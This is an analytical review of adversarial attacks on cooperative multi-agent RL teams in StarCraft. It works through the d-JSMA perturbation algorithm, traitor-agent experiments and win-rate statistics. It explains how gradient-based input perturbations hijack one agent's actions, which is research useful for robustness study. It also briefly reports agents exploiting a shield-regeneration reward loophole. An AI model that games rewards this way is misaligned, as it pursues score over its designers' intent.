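$$A_{ij} = \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial x_j} \qquad\qquad B_{ij} = \sum_{k \neq t}\left(\frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

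*A* is the rate at which the target's Q-value rises, and *B* is the rate at which the total of the other Q-values rises. The saliency score of the pair is

$$S_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_{ij}B_{ij} > 0 \\ -A_{ij}B_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If *A* and *B* have the same sign, the target and its rivals move together, and the pair scores zero. If the signs differ, some movement of the pair raises the target and lowers the total of the rest. The sign of *A* gives the direction:

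$$d_{ij} = \text{sign}(A_{ij})$$

When *A* is positive, the attacker increases both features. When it is negative, increasing them would lower the target's Q-value, so the attacker decreases both. At each step of the battle, d-JSMA then works as follows:

1. Start from the true observation with a small step size θ.
2. Compute the gradients of the Q-values with respect to all 96 features.
3. Score every pair of features and choose the pair with the highest *S*.
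4. Change both features by *d* × θ.
5. Run the victim's network on the altered input. If the target action now has the highest Q-value, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a maximum number of iterations.
6. If the iterations run out, increase θ and try again, up to a maximum θ.

With 96 features there are 4,560 pairs to score. Groups of three might offer better combinations, but there are 142,880 of them, and the attacker has to score the groups again after every update.

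The attack starts with a small step because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current input, and a long step can land where the slopes are quite different. Lin and colleagues found that no fixed step size θ worked well throughout and that a large θ did not always beat a small one. They suspect this is because the gradients change rapidly. Starting small also keeps the change to the observation small when the target action is easy to reach, and the attack uses larger steps when it is not.

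The procedure sets no explicit limit on the total change. The limits on iterations and θ restrict it indirectly, but Lin and colleagues do not give their values. The update, as printed, also does not keep features between −1 and 1, whereas the 2015 method stopped using a pixel once it reached the end of its range. More recent attacks tend to fix the limit in advance. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, also chooses target actions first, but keeps the perturbation within a set bound after every update.

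The main experiments treat every feature as continuous, although some, such as a unit's type, can take only a few values. Lin and colleagues also ran the attack on the continuous features alone and noticed no major difference. This result does not show whether the changes to the observations are small or realistic by other standards.

### One pair worked by hand

Suppose the victim has three available actions. Attacking leads with a Q-value of 9.00, the target action, moving away, has 8.75, and stopping has 8.50. The gradients for one pair of features are:

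| | Feature *i* | Feature *j* | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move away (target) | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Attack | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Stop | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Attack and stop, summed | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

Neither feature would pass alone. Increasing *i* raises the target at a rate of 0.6 but also raises the sum of the others at a rate of 0.5, and decreasing *i* lowers both. Increasing *j* lowers the target slightly and the others a great deal, and decreasing *j* raises them all.

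Together, the strong effect of *i* on the target outweighs the small loss from *j*, and the strong effect of *j* on the rivals outweighs the rise from *i*. So *A* is 0.5, *B* is −0.4 and the score is

$$S_{ij} = -(0.5)(-0.4) = 0.2$$

*A* is positive, so the attacker increases both features. With θ at 0.1, the target's Q-value rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the Q-value for attacking falls by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the gradients stay constant and the same pair keeps the highest score, the search goes like this:

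| Updates | Move away (target) | Attack | Gap | L1 norm spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.75 | 9.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.80 | 8.98 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 8.85 | 8.96 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 8.90 | 8.94 | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.95 | 8.92 | −0.03 | 0.8 |

After the fourth update, the victim moves away. Each of the two features has changed by 0.4 and the other 94 are unchanged, so the perturbation has an L1 norm of 0.8 and an L-infinity norm of 0.4.

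The example also shows a weakness in the score. *B* adds up all the rival actions, but the target only has to overtake the leading rival. Suppose the gradients for attacking were 0.7 and −0.1, and those for stopping were −0.2 and −0.8. The sums would still be 0.5 and −0.9, and the pair would still score 0.2. But each update would raise the target by 0.05 and attacking by 0.06, so the gap would widen by 0.01. The fall in the sum would come entirely from stopping, which was not going to be chosen anyway. With ten rivals instead of two, the sum is an even poorer guide to how the leading one changes.

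A later attack avoids this by working on the gap itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, look for the perturbation δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\| + \max\Big(\max_{a \neq t} Z_a(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big)$$

where *Z* is the network's raw score for an action. The part after the plus sign is the target's distance behind its strongest rival, and it drops to zero once the target draws level. The misleading pair would increase this loss, so a search guided by the loss would not move it upwards. Chen and colleagues took the formula from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Lin and colleagues had considered that method in 2020 but did not use it, because they would have needed a differentiable loss that also encoded the constraints on SMAC's inputs.

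### Win rates at each step size

Lin and colleagues played 100 battles with each combination of step size and target rule. They use the name JSMA for their pairwise method with a fixed θ, and d-JSMA for the version in which θ grows. The team won this share of its battles:

| Step size θ | Local worst | OW | OWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 83% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
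| Dynamic | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At θ = 0.1, the simple rule made the team lose almost every game, while the trained saboteurs barely hurt it. Direct control showed that OW and OWR choose more harmful actions, so the difference must come from how often the perturbation could induce those actions and what the victim did when the perturbation failed. An 83% win rate suggests that the victim still did something useful on many steps.

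This result is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind OWR. Its penalty is based on the assumption that an action is harder to induce the further its Q-value lies below that of the victim's preferred action. Lin and colleagues report that the search failed when this difference became too large. But local worst always picks the action with the lowest Q-value, so its target has the largest possible difference on any given observation. If the difference determined how hard an action is to induce, local worst should have been the hardest rule to carry out with small steps, but it was by far the easiest.

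Something else must affect the difficulty. An action's Q-value could be very low but respond strongly to the inputs, so that a few small changes would make it the highest. The rules also lead the victim into different situations in the battle, some of which may be easier to manipulate than others. Lin and colleagues did not test either explanation.

On this map, the attack can reduce the team's win rate to zero without its more elaborate parts. Fixed steps of 0.5 with local-worst targets left the team without a win, and that version needs neither a trained saboteur nor a growing θ. The methods' results differ only in team reward.

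### Damage and perturbation size

Lin and colleagues also report how far each attack lowered the team reward from 20 and the average L1 norm it needed. The rows for direct control, which involves no perturbation, come from subtracting their earlier results from 20:

| Attack | Reduction in team reward | Mean L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control, OWR | 10.65 | – |
| d-JSMA, OWR | 10.62 | 8.33 |
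| Direct control, OW | 10.61 | – |
| d-JSMA, OW | 10.54 | 9.01 |
| JSMA (θ = 0.9), OWR | 10.43 | 9.80 |
| JSMA (θ = 0.9), OW | 10.42 | 9.62 |
| JSMA (θ = 0.9), local worst | 9.78 | 6.34 |
| Direct control, local worst | 9.48 | – |
| Direct control, random | 8.90 | – |
| it-FGSM, local worst | 8.36 | 20.37 |

With d-JSMA and OWR, altering the victim's observations did almost exactly as much harm as controlling its actions directly. The difference of 0.03 corresponds to about 1.5 raw points of damage per battle. In replays, Lin and colleagues saw the victim occasionally take an action that did not suit the attacker, but the attack soon regained control. This is strong evidence that step two is barely an obstacle for an attacker who has the victim's weights and enough freedom to alter its input.

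It-FGSM used more than twice the L1 norm of JSMA and achieved less. It changes nearly every feature, so its L1 norm of 20.37 averages about 0.21 for each of the 96 features, while JSMA changes only a few. With θ at 0.9, each JSMA update adds at most 1.8 to the L1 norm, so its average of 6.34 requires at least 3.5 updates per observation on average. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Atari, where large changes to a few pixels lowered scores more than tiny changes to all of them. But in the StarCraft test, a single update with θ at 0.9 moves a feature across almost half its range, and the L1 norm does not measure how far each feature moves.

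Among the pairwise attacks, the one with local-worst targets used the least perturbation, about 24% less than d-JSMA with OWR. The OWR attack also required a full training run, but it lowered the reward by a further 0.84, or about 43 raw points, in battles the team was losing anyway. The two attacks differ in both step rule and targets, and Lin and colleagues don't report the L1 norm for d-JSMA with local-worst targets, which is needed to separate the two effects on perturbation size.

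The local-worst attack lowered the reward by 9.78, while direct control with the same rule lowered it by only 9.48, even though direct control always produces the intended action. Chance could explain some of the difference. The failed attempts may also have helped, because the action with the lowest Q-value is not always the most harmful, and a failed attempt can cause the victim to take a worse one. The false observations also enter the victim's memory and affect its later Q-values, which does not happen when the attacker sets the action directly.

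The growing step has more support. Compared with a fixed θ of 0.9, it lowered the mean L1 norm by 6% with OW targets and by 15% with OWR targets, and the damage rose slightly in both cases. The L1 norm varies widely between steps. For d-JSMA with OWR, the mean is 8.33, but values near zero are the most common and the plotted range extends to 70. The attacker therefore changed little or nothing at many steps, but changed much of the victim's input at some.

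### How much the results can support

The benefit of OWR's penalty is doubtful. With the growing step, OWR beat OW by 0.08 in reward and needed 7.5% less perturbation, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps. With θ fixed at 0.9, OWR needed slightly more perturbation than OW (9.80 against 9.62) to do practically the same damage. At θ = 0.1, their win rates differed by two battles in a hundred. OW and OWR are also separately trained networks, and two OW networks from different training runs might differ by as much. Without error bars or repeated runs, these figures are not enough to establish that the penalty caused the difference, especially since the loss as printed may not affect training at all.

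Zero wins in 100 battles is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 3%, because a team with that rate would still lose 100 battles in a row about one time in twenty. The 2% for local worst at θ = 0.1 is therefore indistinguishable from the 0% at larger steps. The gap between 2% and 83% is far too large to be chance. So is the drop from the baseline of about 99%, as seven of the twelve settings produced no wins in a total of 700 battles. The FGSM results seem to come from a different number of battles, since neither 28.7% nor 7.33% is possible with 100. Both would fit 150 or 300.

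These calculations treat the battles as independent, which is questionable on 2s3z. *SMACv2* reports that teams trained with MAPPO, a different learning method, did as well on this map when each agent received only the time step and its own identity as when agents received full observations. Such a team plays a fixed sequence of actions, which works only if every battle unfolds in nearly the same way, so 100 games on 2s3z may be closer to one battle repeated 100 times than to 100 different tests. The finding also means that a team can win on this map without using most of the information that the attacker alters.

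These results all come from one map and one victim, a Stalker. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same set-up, a QMIX team on 2s3z with one Stalker as the victim, and averaged its results over ten random seeds. It confirmed that altering the Stalker's observations greatly reduces both reward and win rate. Its new attack lowered the reward more than the method it took from Lin and colleagues, but it labels that method FGSMLW, which suggests FGSM with local-worst targets, the weakest attack in the 2020 comparison. If so, its results support the general vulnerability but do not test d-JSMA or OWR.

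Lin and colleagues also report no battles in which the victim's observations changed by the same amount in random directions, which would have been a useful control. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise usually has little effect on a network because its contributions in different directions tend to cancel out. But a mean L1 norm of 8 or 9 is large for 96 features. If random changes of that size also made the Stalker useless, much of the win-rate collapse could be produced without gradients or a target action.

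## Why losing one agent's cooperation loses the battle

Disrupting one Stalker in a team of five units takes the team from winning nearly every battle to winning none. Lin and colleagues had suspected that cooperation makes such teams strong but also more vulnerable when one member fails. Their result fits that idea, but it also has simpler explanations.

The team may lose because it is outnumbered, since a Stalker that doesn't fight leaves four units against five. The Stalker may also mislead its teammates, who react to what they see and could follow it into a bad position. Or the scoring may exaggerate the harm, because a win rate counts a narrow loss the same as a rout, so a moderate loss of strength could turn every win into a defeat. More than one of these explanations could be true. But if missing strength explains most of the collapse, the attack is weak evidence about cooperation,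 because any small army would suffer from losing a fifth of its units.

### What a reward of 9.4 means on 2s3z

The team reward shows how badly the team loses, which the win rate hides. With the health and shield figures from Leroy and colleagues, the enemy army on 2s3z starts with 2 × (80 + 80) + 3 × (100 + 50) = 770 points of health and shields. The full reward breaks down like this:

| Source of reward | Raw points | Scaled reward |
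|---|---|---|
| Damage to the whole enemy army | 770 | 15.10 |
| Five kills | 50 | 0.98 |
| Victory | 200 | 3.92 |
| Total | 1,020 | 20.00 |

OW lowered the average reward by 10.61, to 9.39. The lost victory bonus accounts for 3.92 of that drop, and reduced damage and fewer kills account for the other 6.69. The win rate fell to zero, but the team still earned 479 of the 820 raw points available for damage and kills, a drop of about 42%. If it typically killed two enemies per battle, about 459 of those points came from damage, equal to 60% of the enemy army's starting health and shields.

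Most of these defeats were still not close. A team that loses with a single enemy left on one point of health scores almost 15.9, far above 9.39.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test and also recorded how many enemies were killed. They trained one Stalker on 2s3z as a "traitor" and set its actions directly. The QMIX team won none of 32 battles. Its average reward was 10.07, close to the 2020 figure, but it killed an average of only 1.34 of the five enemies. That reward corresponds to about 500 points of damage. The dead enemies account for roughly 200 of these, which leaves about 80 points for each survivor.

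Wounding enemies without killing them does little to protect the team, because a wounded StarCraft unit hits as hard as a healthy one. This is why Samvelyan and colleagues describe "focus fire", in which units attack one enemy together until it dies, as an important technique. A team that does 65% of the necessary damage but makes only 27% of the necessary kills has either lost some of that coordination or lacks the firepower to kill the enemies it wounds.

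Shields complicate the estimate because agents earn points again for damaging a shield that has regenerated. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes SMAC agents that learned to exploit this for extra reward before a patch closed the loophole. The damage remaining on the enemy army at the end of a battle may therefore have been well below 60%.

### A model of fighting one unit short

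When battles are scored only as wins or losses, a small loss of strength can change the result, because the disadvantage grows during the battle. A side with fewer units does less damage, so more enemies survive to shoot back and its remaining units die faster.

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester described this process during the First World War. In his model, *n* is the number of units on the team, *m* is the number of enemies, *c* sets the pace of the fighting and *k* is a skill factor, the number of times more effective each team unit is than an enemy unit:

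$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -ckn \qquad\qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = -cm$$

Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of units firing at it. These two equations keep *kn*² − *m*² constant, because its rate of change is −2*cknm* + 2*cknm* = 0. The team therefore wins if

$$kn^2 > m^2$$

which is why the result is called the square law. Five units beat five if *k* is above 1. If one of the five drops out, the team needs 16*k* > 25, or *k* above 1.56. A team of 25 that loses one unit needs only 576*k* > 625, or *k* above 1.09.

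Suppose *k* is 1.5. With all five units, the team wins with about 2.9 units left. With four, it loses with one enemy left. In this model, losing one unit turns a fairly comfortable win into a certain defeat. Luck in real battles would normally make the win rate fall more gradually. But battles on 2s3z unfold in nearly the same way each time, so the win rate there may drop nearly as sharply as in the model.

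The square law assumes that every unit can always reach an enemy. This is more realistic for Stalkers than for Zealots, which fight hand to hand and may have to wait for room to attack. If units pair off and fight one against one, the team wins when *kn* > *m*, so four units beat five if *k* is only slightly above 1.25.

The trained team's *k* is hard to determine. Without a traitor, Guo and colleagues' QMIX team lost an average of 0.84 units on 2s3z while killing nearly all five enemies. In the square-law model, finishing with 4.16 of five units requires a *k* of about 3.2. At that value, four equally skilled units would beat five enemies with nearly three units left. The estimate is too high if the survivors were close to death, but four units would lose only if it were more than twice the true value.

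So if each remaining unit kept its skill, the lost strength alone should not have cost the team its wins. Skill in these battles depends on the line-up, though. Samvelyan and colleagues report that on SMAC, QMIX won 97% of battles when three Stalkers and five Zealots faced an identical army, but 2% when the enemy had one more Zealot, even though it had trained for that match-up. The square law requires a *k* of only 1.27 against the larger army, less than on 2s3z with a missing Stalker.

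This is good evidence that an army of Stalkers and Zealots can lose nearly every battle just from being one unit short, but weaker evidence that it must. Samvelyan and colleagues suspect that agents in many of their hardest battles didn't explore enough to find a winning strategy, so better training might have raised the 2% win rate.

### Attacks on larger teams

If missing strength matters, one bad agent should do less harm in a larger team. Hu and Zhang tested QMIX teams of several sizes in their 2022 study. They changed the victims' actions directly and penalised each change. For each setting they trained five attackers, discarded those with the highest and lowest win rates, and played 1,000 battles with each of the others. The ranges below cover the three attackers that remained, and in some rows more than one penalty:

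| Map | Victims | *k* needed without them | Wins before | Wins under attack | Steps changed per victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 of 3 Marines | 2.25 | 97.2% | 0% | 4 of 23 |
| 2s3z | 1 of 5 | 1.56 | 97.5% | 0.4–0.5% | 11–12 of 120 |
| 8m | 1 of 8 Marines | 1.31 | 87.9% | 0.1–0.2% | 5–7 of 27 |
| 1c3s5z | The Colossus, 1 of 9 | 1.27 | 99.5% | 0–0.1% | 4 of 45 |
| 1c3s5z | A Stalker, 1 of 9 | 1.27 | 99.5% | 80–86% | 13–52 of 60–69 |
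| 1c3s5z | A Zealot, 1 of 9 | 1.27 | 99.5% | 77–93% | 9–45 of 49–61 |
| 25m | 1 of 25 Marines | 1.09 | 98.4% | 66–74% | 30–52 of 47–63 |
| 25m | 3 of 25 Marines | 1.29 | 98.4% | 44–45% | 3–5 of 51 |
| 25m | 5 of 25 Marines | 1.56 | 98.4% | 16–19% | 3–4 of 58 |

The *k* column assumes that the victims contribute nothing and that every unit is worth the same. On 25m, attacking more Marines raises the skill needed to win in the model and lowers the actual win rate, even though the attackers who controlled three or five Marines changed each one's actions at far fewer steps. Controlling five of 25 Marines removes the same fraction of the team as controlling one of five, and both attacks cause a severe drop in win rate.

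The model does much worse between maps. Losing one of eight Marines and losing three of 25 require almost the same *k*, but the team won almost no battles in the first case and 44% in the second. The team on 8m had a lower starting win rate, which suggests it had less skill to spare and could explain part of the difference.

The results on 1c3s5z show that the type of unit attacked matters as well as the number of units. Hu and Zhang conclude that the Colossus, a large unit, matters more to the team than a Stalker or Zealot. Changing about four of the Colossus's actions caused almost complete defeat, but the team still won at least 80% of its battles when an attacker changed about 50 of a Stalker's actions. So a QMIX team can withstand continual interference with one member if the others are strong enough to compensate.

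Hu and Zhang also tried the local-worst rule at every step on some maps, which allows a closer comparison with Lin and colleagues' 2020 experiment. With one unit under this rule, the team on 25m won 71.8% of its battles (one Marine) and the team on 1c3s5z won 78.4% (one Stalker). Lin and colleagues' team on 2s3z won 1.0% when the rule directly controlled a Stalker. The near-total collapse on 2s3z therefore depends heavily on the team's small size and the value of the unit attacked.

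### Did the team lose, or did time run out?

In Hu and Zhang's main test, battles on the 2s3z map were unusually long, averaging 119.5 to 119.7 steps. The limit on this map is 120 steps, and a time-out counts as a defeat.

Almost all these battles must have reached the limit. In the other test on this map, battles lasted 44 to 46 steps on average. If battles that finished early in the main test took 45 to 60 steps, each ended at least 60 steps before the limit. The average over all battles was only 0.3 to 0.5 steps below the limit, so fewer than one battle in 100 would have finished early. The team won about that many, so nearly all of its "defeats" were time-outs.

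A time-out means that both armies had at least one unit left. This can happen even when the enemy has clearly won the fight. In replays of their local-worst rule, Lin and colleagues saw the victim walk out of the enemy's sight and stay hidden after its teammates had died, so it was still alive when the battle ended. Hu and Zhang's long battles probably ended the same way, although they do not report how many units survived on either side.

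The time-outs also make the attack look sparser than it was. The attacker changed 11 of 120 steps, or 9%, but if the real fighting ended after about 45 steps, it may have changed a quarter of the steps during the fighting. Once the Stalker was far away, the attacker may not have needed to act again. Training hardly ever put a lone unit out of sight of everyone, so the Stalker's own network may have had no useful response.

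Time-outs did not cause the collapse, though. When Hu and Zhang attacked a different unit on 2s3z, the team won no battles, and the battles lasted only 44 to 46 steps on average. Most must have ended with the enemy destroying the whole team. If Hu and Zhang number the units in the order of the map's name, as they do on 1c3s5z, the unit attacked in the long battles was a Stalker and the second unit was a Zealot. The attacker had to change about half of the second unit's actions to get this result.

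### Eleven Marines with a traitor

Guo and colleagues' experiment with Marines tests the effect of missing strength more directly. In the SMAC map 10m_vs_11m, ten Marines face eleven. Guo and colleagues gave the learning side an eleventh Marine to make a new map, 11m, trained normal teams on it, and then replaced one Marine's policy with a traitor's.

The traitor learned from its own observations, without access to the full state of the map. Its reward rose when its teammates took damage or died and fell when the enemy did. This differs from OW, which gained nothing directly from its own team's losses. The other ten Marines kept their trained policies. The results, from 32 battles for each team, were:

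| Team on 11m | Win rate | Own units dead | Enemies dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no traitor | 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| MAPPO, no traitor | 100% | 2.81 | 11.00 |
| QMIX, one traitor | 6.25% | 10.69 | 4.81 |
| MAPPO, one traitor | 0% | 11.00 | 6.31 |

Guo and colleagues compare this with the original ten-against-eleven map, where Samvelyan and colleagues' QMIX team won 97% of its battles. In both cases, ten loyal Marines face eleven enemies. If the traitor had only stayed out of the fight, and the ten loyal Marines had fought as well as a normal team of ten, they should have won nearly every time.

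The gap is far too large to be chance, even with only 32 battles, but the smaller difference between QMIX and MAPPO could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues take that difference as a sign that QMIX is more robust to a traitor. However, the QMIX team won only two battles to the MAPPO team's none, and the MAPPO team killed more enemies.

The obvious explanation is that a team trained as eleven has not learned to fight as ten. The ten-Marine team trained against a larger army from the start, so it had to learn tactics for fighting outnumbered. The eleven-Marine team lost two or three Marines in a normal battle, but by the time it lost the first, it had usually killed or wounded several enemies. It therefore had little experience of fighting eleven healthy enemies with ten Marines.

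Other results from the ten-Marine map support this reply. The hand-written nearest-enemy rule won only 12% of battles there, and agents that learned separately won 34%. A team outnumbered ten to eleven therefore wins reliably only when it coordinates well. A traitor could bring the win rate close to zero by making the others' learned tactics unsuitable, without leading any of them into a trap.

The Marine experiment is therefore evidence that missing strength isn't the whole explanation, at least on that map. It doesn't show whether the team loses because it is unprepared for an absent member or because one of its members actively misleads it. It also can't settle the question for 2s3z, because the army of Stalkers and Zealots that trained against an extra Zealot did much worse than the ten Marines.

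### What the victim does in the replays

The replays mostly show one agent abandoning its team. Under the OW and OWR policies, Lin and colleagues' Stalker left its team at the start of the battle and hid until the others were nearly defeated. It then approached the enemy, usually backed away once the enemy was in sight, and died. Altering the Stalker's observations with d-JSMA and OWR targets produced much the same behaviour. Guo and colleagues' traitor hid behind its team while the others attacked, then moved forward after they had died and was killed too.

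In Guo and colleagues' test, the traitor has a reason to die because its reward rises when its own side takes losses. The reason is less clear for OW. One possibility is that the enemy's shields recharged while the Stalker hid, which could have added to the team reward if the 2020 version of SMAC had the loophole that Dharna and colleagues describe. Getting the Stalker killed would then have ended the battle before the reward rose further. Lin and colleagues did not investigate this.

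An agent that leaves the battle changes what its teammates observe, even if the attack isn't designed to deceive them. Once it is out of sight, they cannot tell it from a dead agent. Their networks then have to choose actions from observations in which one Stalker appears dead and all five enemies are healthy. That combination would have been rare in training, because this team loses fewer than one unit per battle in normal play.

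There is some evidence of more active deception. Lin and colleagues mention that the Stalker sometimes lured teammates, but do not say how often or whether those battles went worse. Guo and colleagues say that their traitor affected its teammates' decisions and led them to defeat, but they did not measure the effect either.

### An attack aimed at the teammates

In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues try to mislead teammates deliberately. Their attacker controls one agent and alters no observations. It tries to choose actions that put the other agents in situations unlike those in their training, where their networks may respond badly.

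To find such actions, the attacker estimates how much the teammates' behaviour would change:

$$\text{KL}\Big(p(u_{-v} \mid a, s)\;\Big\|\;p(u_{-v} \mid a^{*}, s)\Big)$$

*a* is the action the compromised agent would normally take, *a*\* is the attacker's replacement, *s* is the state and *u*<sub>−v</sub> stands for the teammates' actions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if the teammates would behave the same way in both cases and grows as their behaviour diverges. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the sum of this quantity over several future steps.

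A large change in the teammates' behaviour is not necessarily harmful. If a Marine runs away and its teammates retreat, the divergence may be high even though retreating was their best remaining option.

Liu and colleagues compared this attack with three others on 3m, where three Marines face three. One chose its moments at random. Another struck when the compromised agent most strongly preferred one action over the rest. The last, like OW, learned to reduce the team reward. With full access to the agents' policies, the attacks left the QMIX team with these win rates, down from 95.5%:

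| Share of steps changed | Random moments | Strong preference | Aimed at teammates | Aimed at team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| 75% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Aiming the attack at teammates worked no better than choosing moments when the compromised Marine's own action mattered most. Liu and colleagues suspect that errors built up in the models they used to predict the other agents. That could explain weak results when the attacker had to learn those models by watching the team, but here it had the other agents' real policies. In replays of the other three attacks, the compromised Marine moved away until its teammates had died, but in the attack aimed at teammates, it sometimes drew one of them into starting a fight and then ran off.

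Luring can happen, but 3m is a poor map for measuring how much it adds. After losing one of its three Marines, the team would need a *k* above 2.25 to win, so desertion alone may be enough to defeat it.

The difference was easier to see in a second environment, "cooperative navigation", where three agents try to cover three landmarks and no enemy magnifies an early loss. Liu and colleagues trained this team with MADDPG, another multi-agent learning method, and it normally covered an average of 1.61 landmarks. When the attacker changed a quarter of one agent's actions, the average fell to 1.31 with random timing and to 1.01 with the attack aimed at teammates. In one replay, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate arrived, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks.

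This is the best evidence here that one agent's behaviour can mislead the others, although it comes from a different task and training method. When the attacker changed every action, the attack aimed at teammates lost almost all its advantage over a random attack, with the team covering 0.49 landmarks compared with 0.50. Misleading teammates may matter most when the attacker can interfere only occasionally, but the original attack interferes at every step.

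### The control that the original experiment lacks

Lin and colleagues did not test the same team with the victim removed or idle. Removing the Stalker before the battle would show how the other four perform without it. Ordering it to stop at every step would keep it on the map as a target that does no damage.

A team of four trained from scratch against the same five enemies would complete the comparison. The fall in win rate could then be split into three parts:

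$$W_5 - W_{\text{attack}} = (W_5 - W_4) + (W_4 - W_{\text{removed}}) + (W_{\text{removed}} - W_{\text{attack}})$$

*W*<sub>5</sub> is the normal team's win rate, *W*<sub>4</sub> is the win rate of a team trained with four agents, *W*<sub>removed</sub> is the normal team's win rate without its Stalker, and *W*<sub>attack</sub> is the win rate under attack. The differences on the right measure missing strength, lack of practice at fighting as four, and any extra harm from the victim's behaviour.

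Across the two studies, the team of eleven Marines won 100% of its battles, the team trained as ten won 97%, and the QMIX team with a traitor won about 6%. Missing strength then accounts for about 3 points of the drop, and the remaining 91 come from lack of practice, the traitor's behaviour or both. Separating those two causes would require testing the eleven-Marine team with one Marine removed, which Guo and colleagues did not do.

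Both middle terms are unknown on 2s3z. The 3.4% win rate with a randomly acting Stalker suggests that the team might also win very few battles without the Stalker. If so, any extra harm would barely change the win rate, and the team reward would be the better measure. A reward of about 9.4 with the Stalker removed would mean that the trained saboteur did no more damage than the Stalker's absence.

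## Whether the collapse survives smaller perturbations

Lin and colleagues call their attacker's change to the Stalker's observation "a minor modification". The changes that cut the win rate to zero had a mean L1 norm of 8.33, over 96 features that range from −1 to 1. That averages about 0.09 per feature, but d-JSMA can put most of the change into a few features.

Later tests usually limit the L-infinity norm instead, to 0.1 or 0.05. Most also change which agents are victims, or how many, so a weaker result can't be attributed to the smaller perturbation alone.

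### How large a change of 8.33 is

Under an L-infinity limit of 0.1, changing all 96 features by the full amount gives an L1 norm of 9.6, slightly more than the original attack's average of 8.33. An attacker must change at least 84 features to reach that average. Without the limit, d-JSMA could reach it by changing ten features by about 0.83 each.

The smallest step size in the 2020 tests was also 0.1, but the step size does not limit the total change to a feature. The attack can choose the same pair of features repeatedly, so five updates may move both by 0.5. The 2% win rate with that step size and local-worst targets therefore does not show that small changes are enough to cause the collapse.

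How much the choice of norm matters depends on the victim's network. Let *g*<sub>i</sub> be the rate at which the target action gains on the victim's preferred action as feature *i* increases. If these rates stay constant, the largest gains that the two budgets allow are

$$8.33 \times \max_i |g_i| \;\;\text{(L1 norm of 8.33)} \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times \sum_i |g_i| \;\;\text{(L-infinity limit of 0.1)}$$

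The L1 budget lets the attacker concentrate its changes on the most responsive features, while the L-infinity limit forces it to collect small gains from all of them. If all 96 rates are equal, the L-infinity limit allows a slightly larger total gain. But if ten features have a rate of 1 and the other 86 have a rate of 0.1, the L1 budget allows a gain of 8.33 and the L-infinity limit allows only 0.1 × (10 + 8.6) = 1.86. Unequal rates are more likely, so an L-infinity limit of 0.1 is probably much tighter than the L1 budget.

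Samvelyan and colleagues divide each feature by its maximum value, and a unit can see up to a distance of nine. A change of 0.1 therefore shifts an enemy's reported distance by 0.9, or a Zealot's reported health by ten points out of 100. Distance, health and shield are never negative, so they range only from 0 to 1 rather than from −1 to 1. For these features, a single step of 0.9 is almost the whole scale, enough to make a healthy Zealot look nearly dead.

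An average perturbation in the original attack was also large enough to hide an enemy. For example, an undamaged Zealot three units to the right of the Stalker and four units up is five units away. Its distance and position entries are 0.56, 0.33 and 0.44, and it has four entries of 1, for its attack flag, health, shield and type. An absent unit appears as all zeros, so hiding the Zealot takes a perturbation with an L1 norm of 5.33. An attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 could not hide the Zealot this way.

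### Which inputs an attacker could change

The size of a perturbation matters less if the attacker could never make that change. The victim's 96 inputs seem to be 80 observed features plus its previous action and identity code. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports 80 observed features on 2s3z.

This breakdown is uncertain. Samvelyan and colleagues also describe terrain readings, which give height and walkability at eight points around a unit, and these 16 numbers would also raise the total from 80 to 96. The previous action and identity code are the more likely explanation because standard QMIX code appends them by default, so terrain readings would be added on top of them.

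An attacker who can rewrite a unit's record of its own last action probably has access to the unit's software, and could replace the next action without manipulating the network's input.

The original attack probably doesn't depend on these inputs. Lin and colleagues noticed no major difference when they perturbed only the continuous features, which should exclude the previous action and the identity code. In SMAClite's description of the observation, 47 of the 80 entries are continuous: the distance, two position coordinates, health and shield of each of the nine other units, and the victim's own health and shield. So the attack seems to work through these 47 entries alone, all of which a sensor might measure. However, they report this result in one sentence, without win rates or perturbation sizes.

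Changing only continuous features can still produce an impossible observation. Each unit's distance and its x and y coordinates describe the same location, so an enemy 0.3 across and 0.4 up must be 0.5 away. d-JSMA can raise the distance to 0.9 without changing the coordinates. A false radar echo would normally change all three together, so a real attacker has fewer independent choices than the number of features suggests.

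Small perturbations can also produce observations that never occur in the game. FGSM shifts nearly every entry, including the flags and the zeros that stand for absent units, so the Stalker may observe an enemy with a tenth of its health and an attack flag of 0.1. Hiding a whole enemy is a much larger change by either norm, but it produces an observation that the Stalker could receive in play. The 2026 paper on breaking interactions includes an attacker closer to this, which sets selected entries of an agent's observation to zero.

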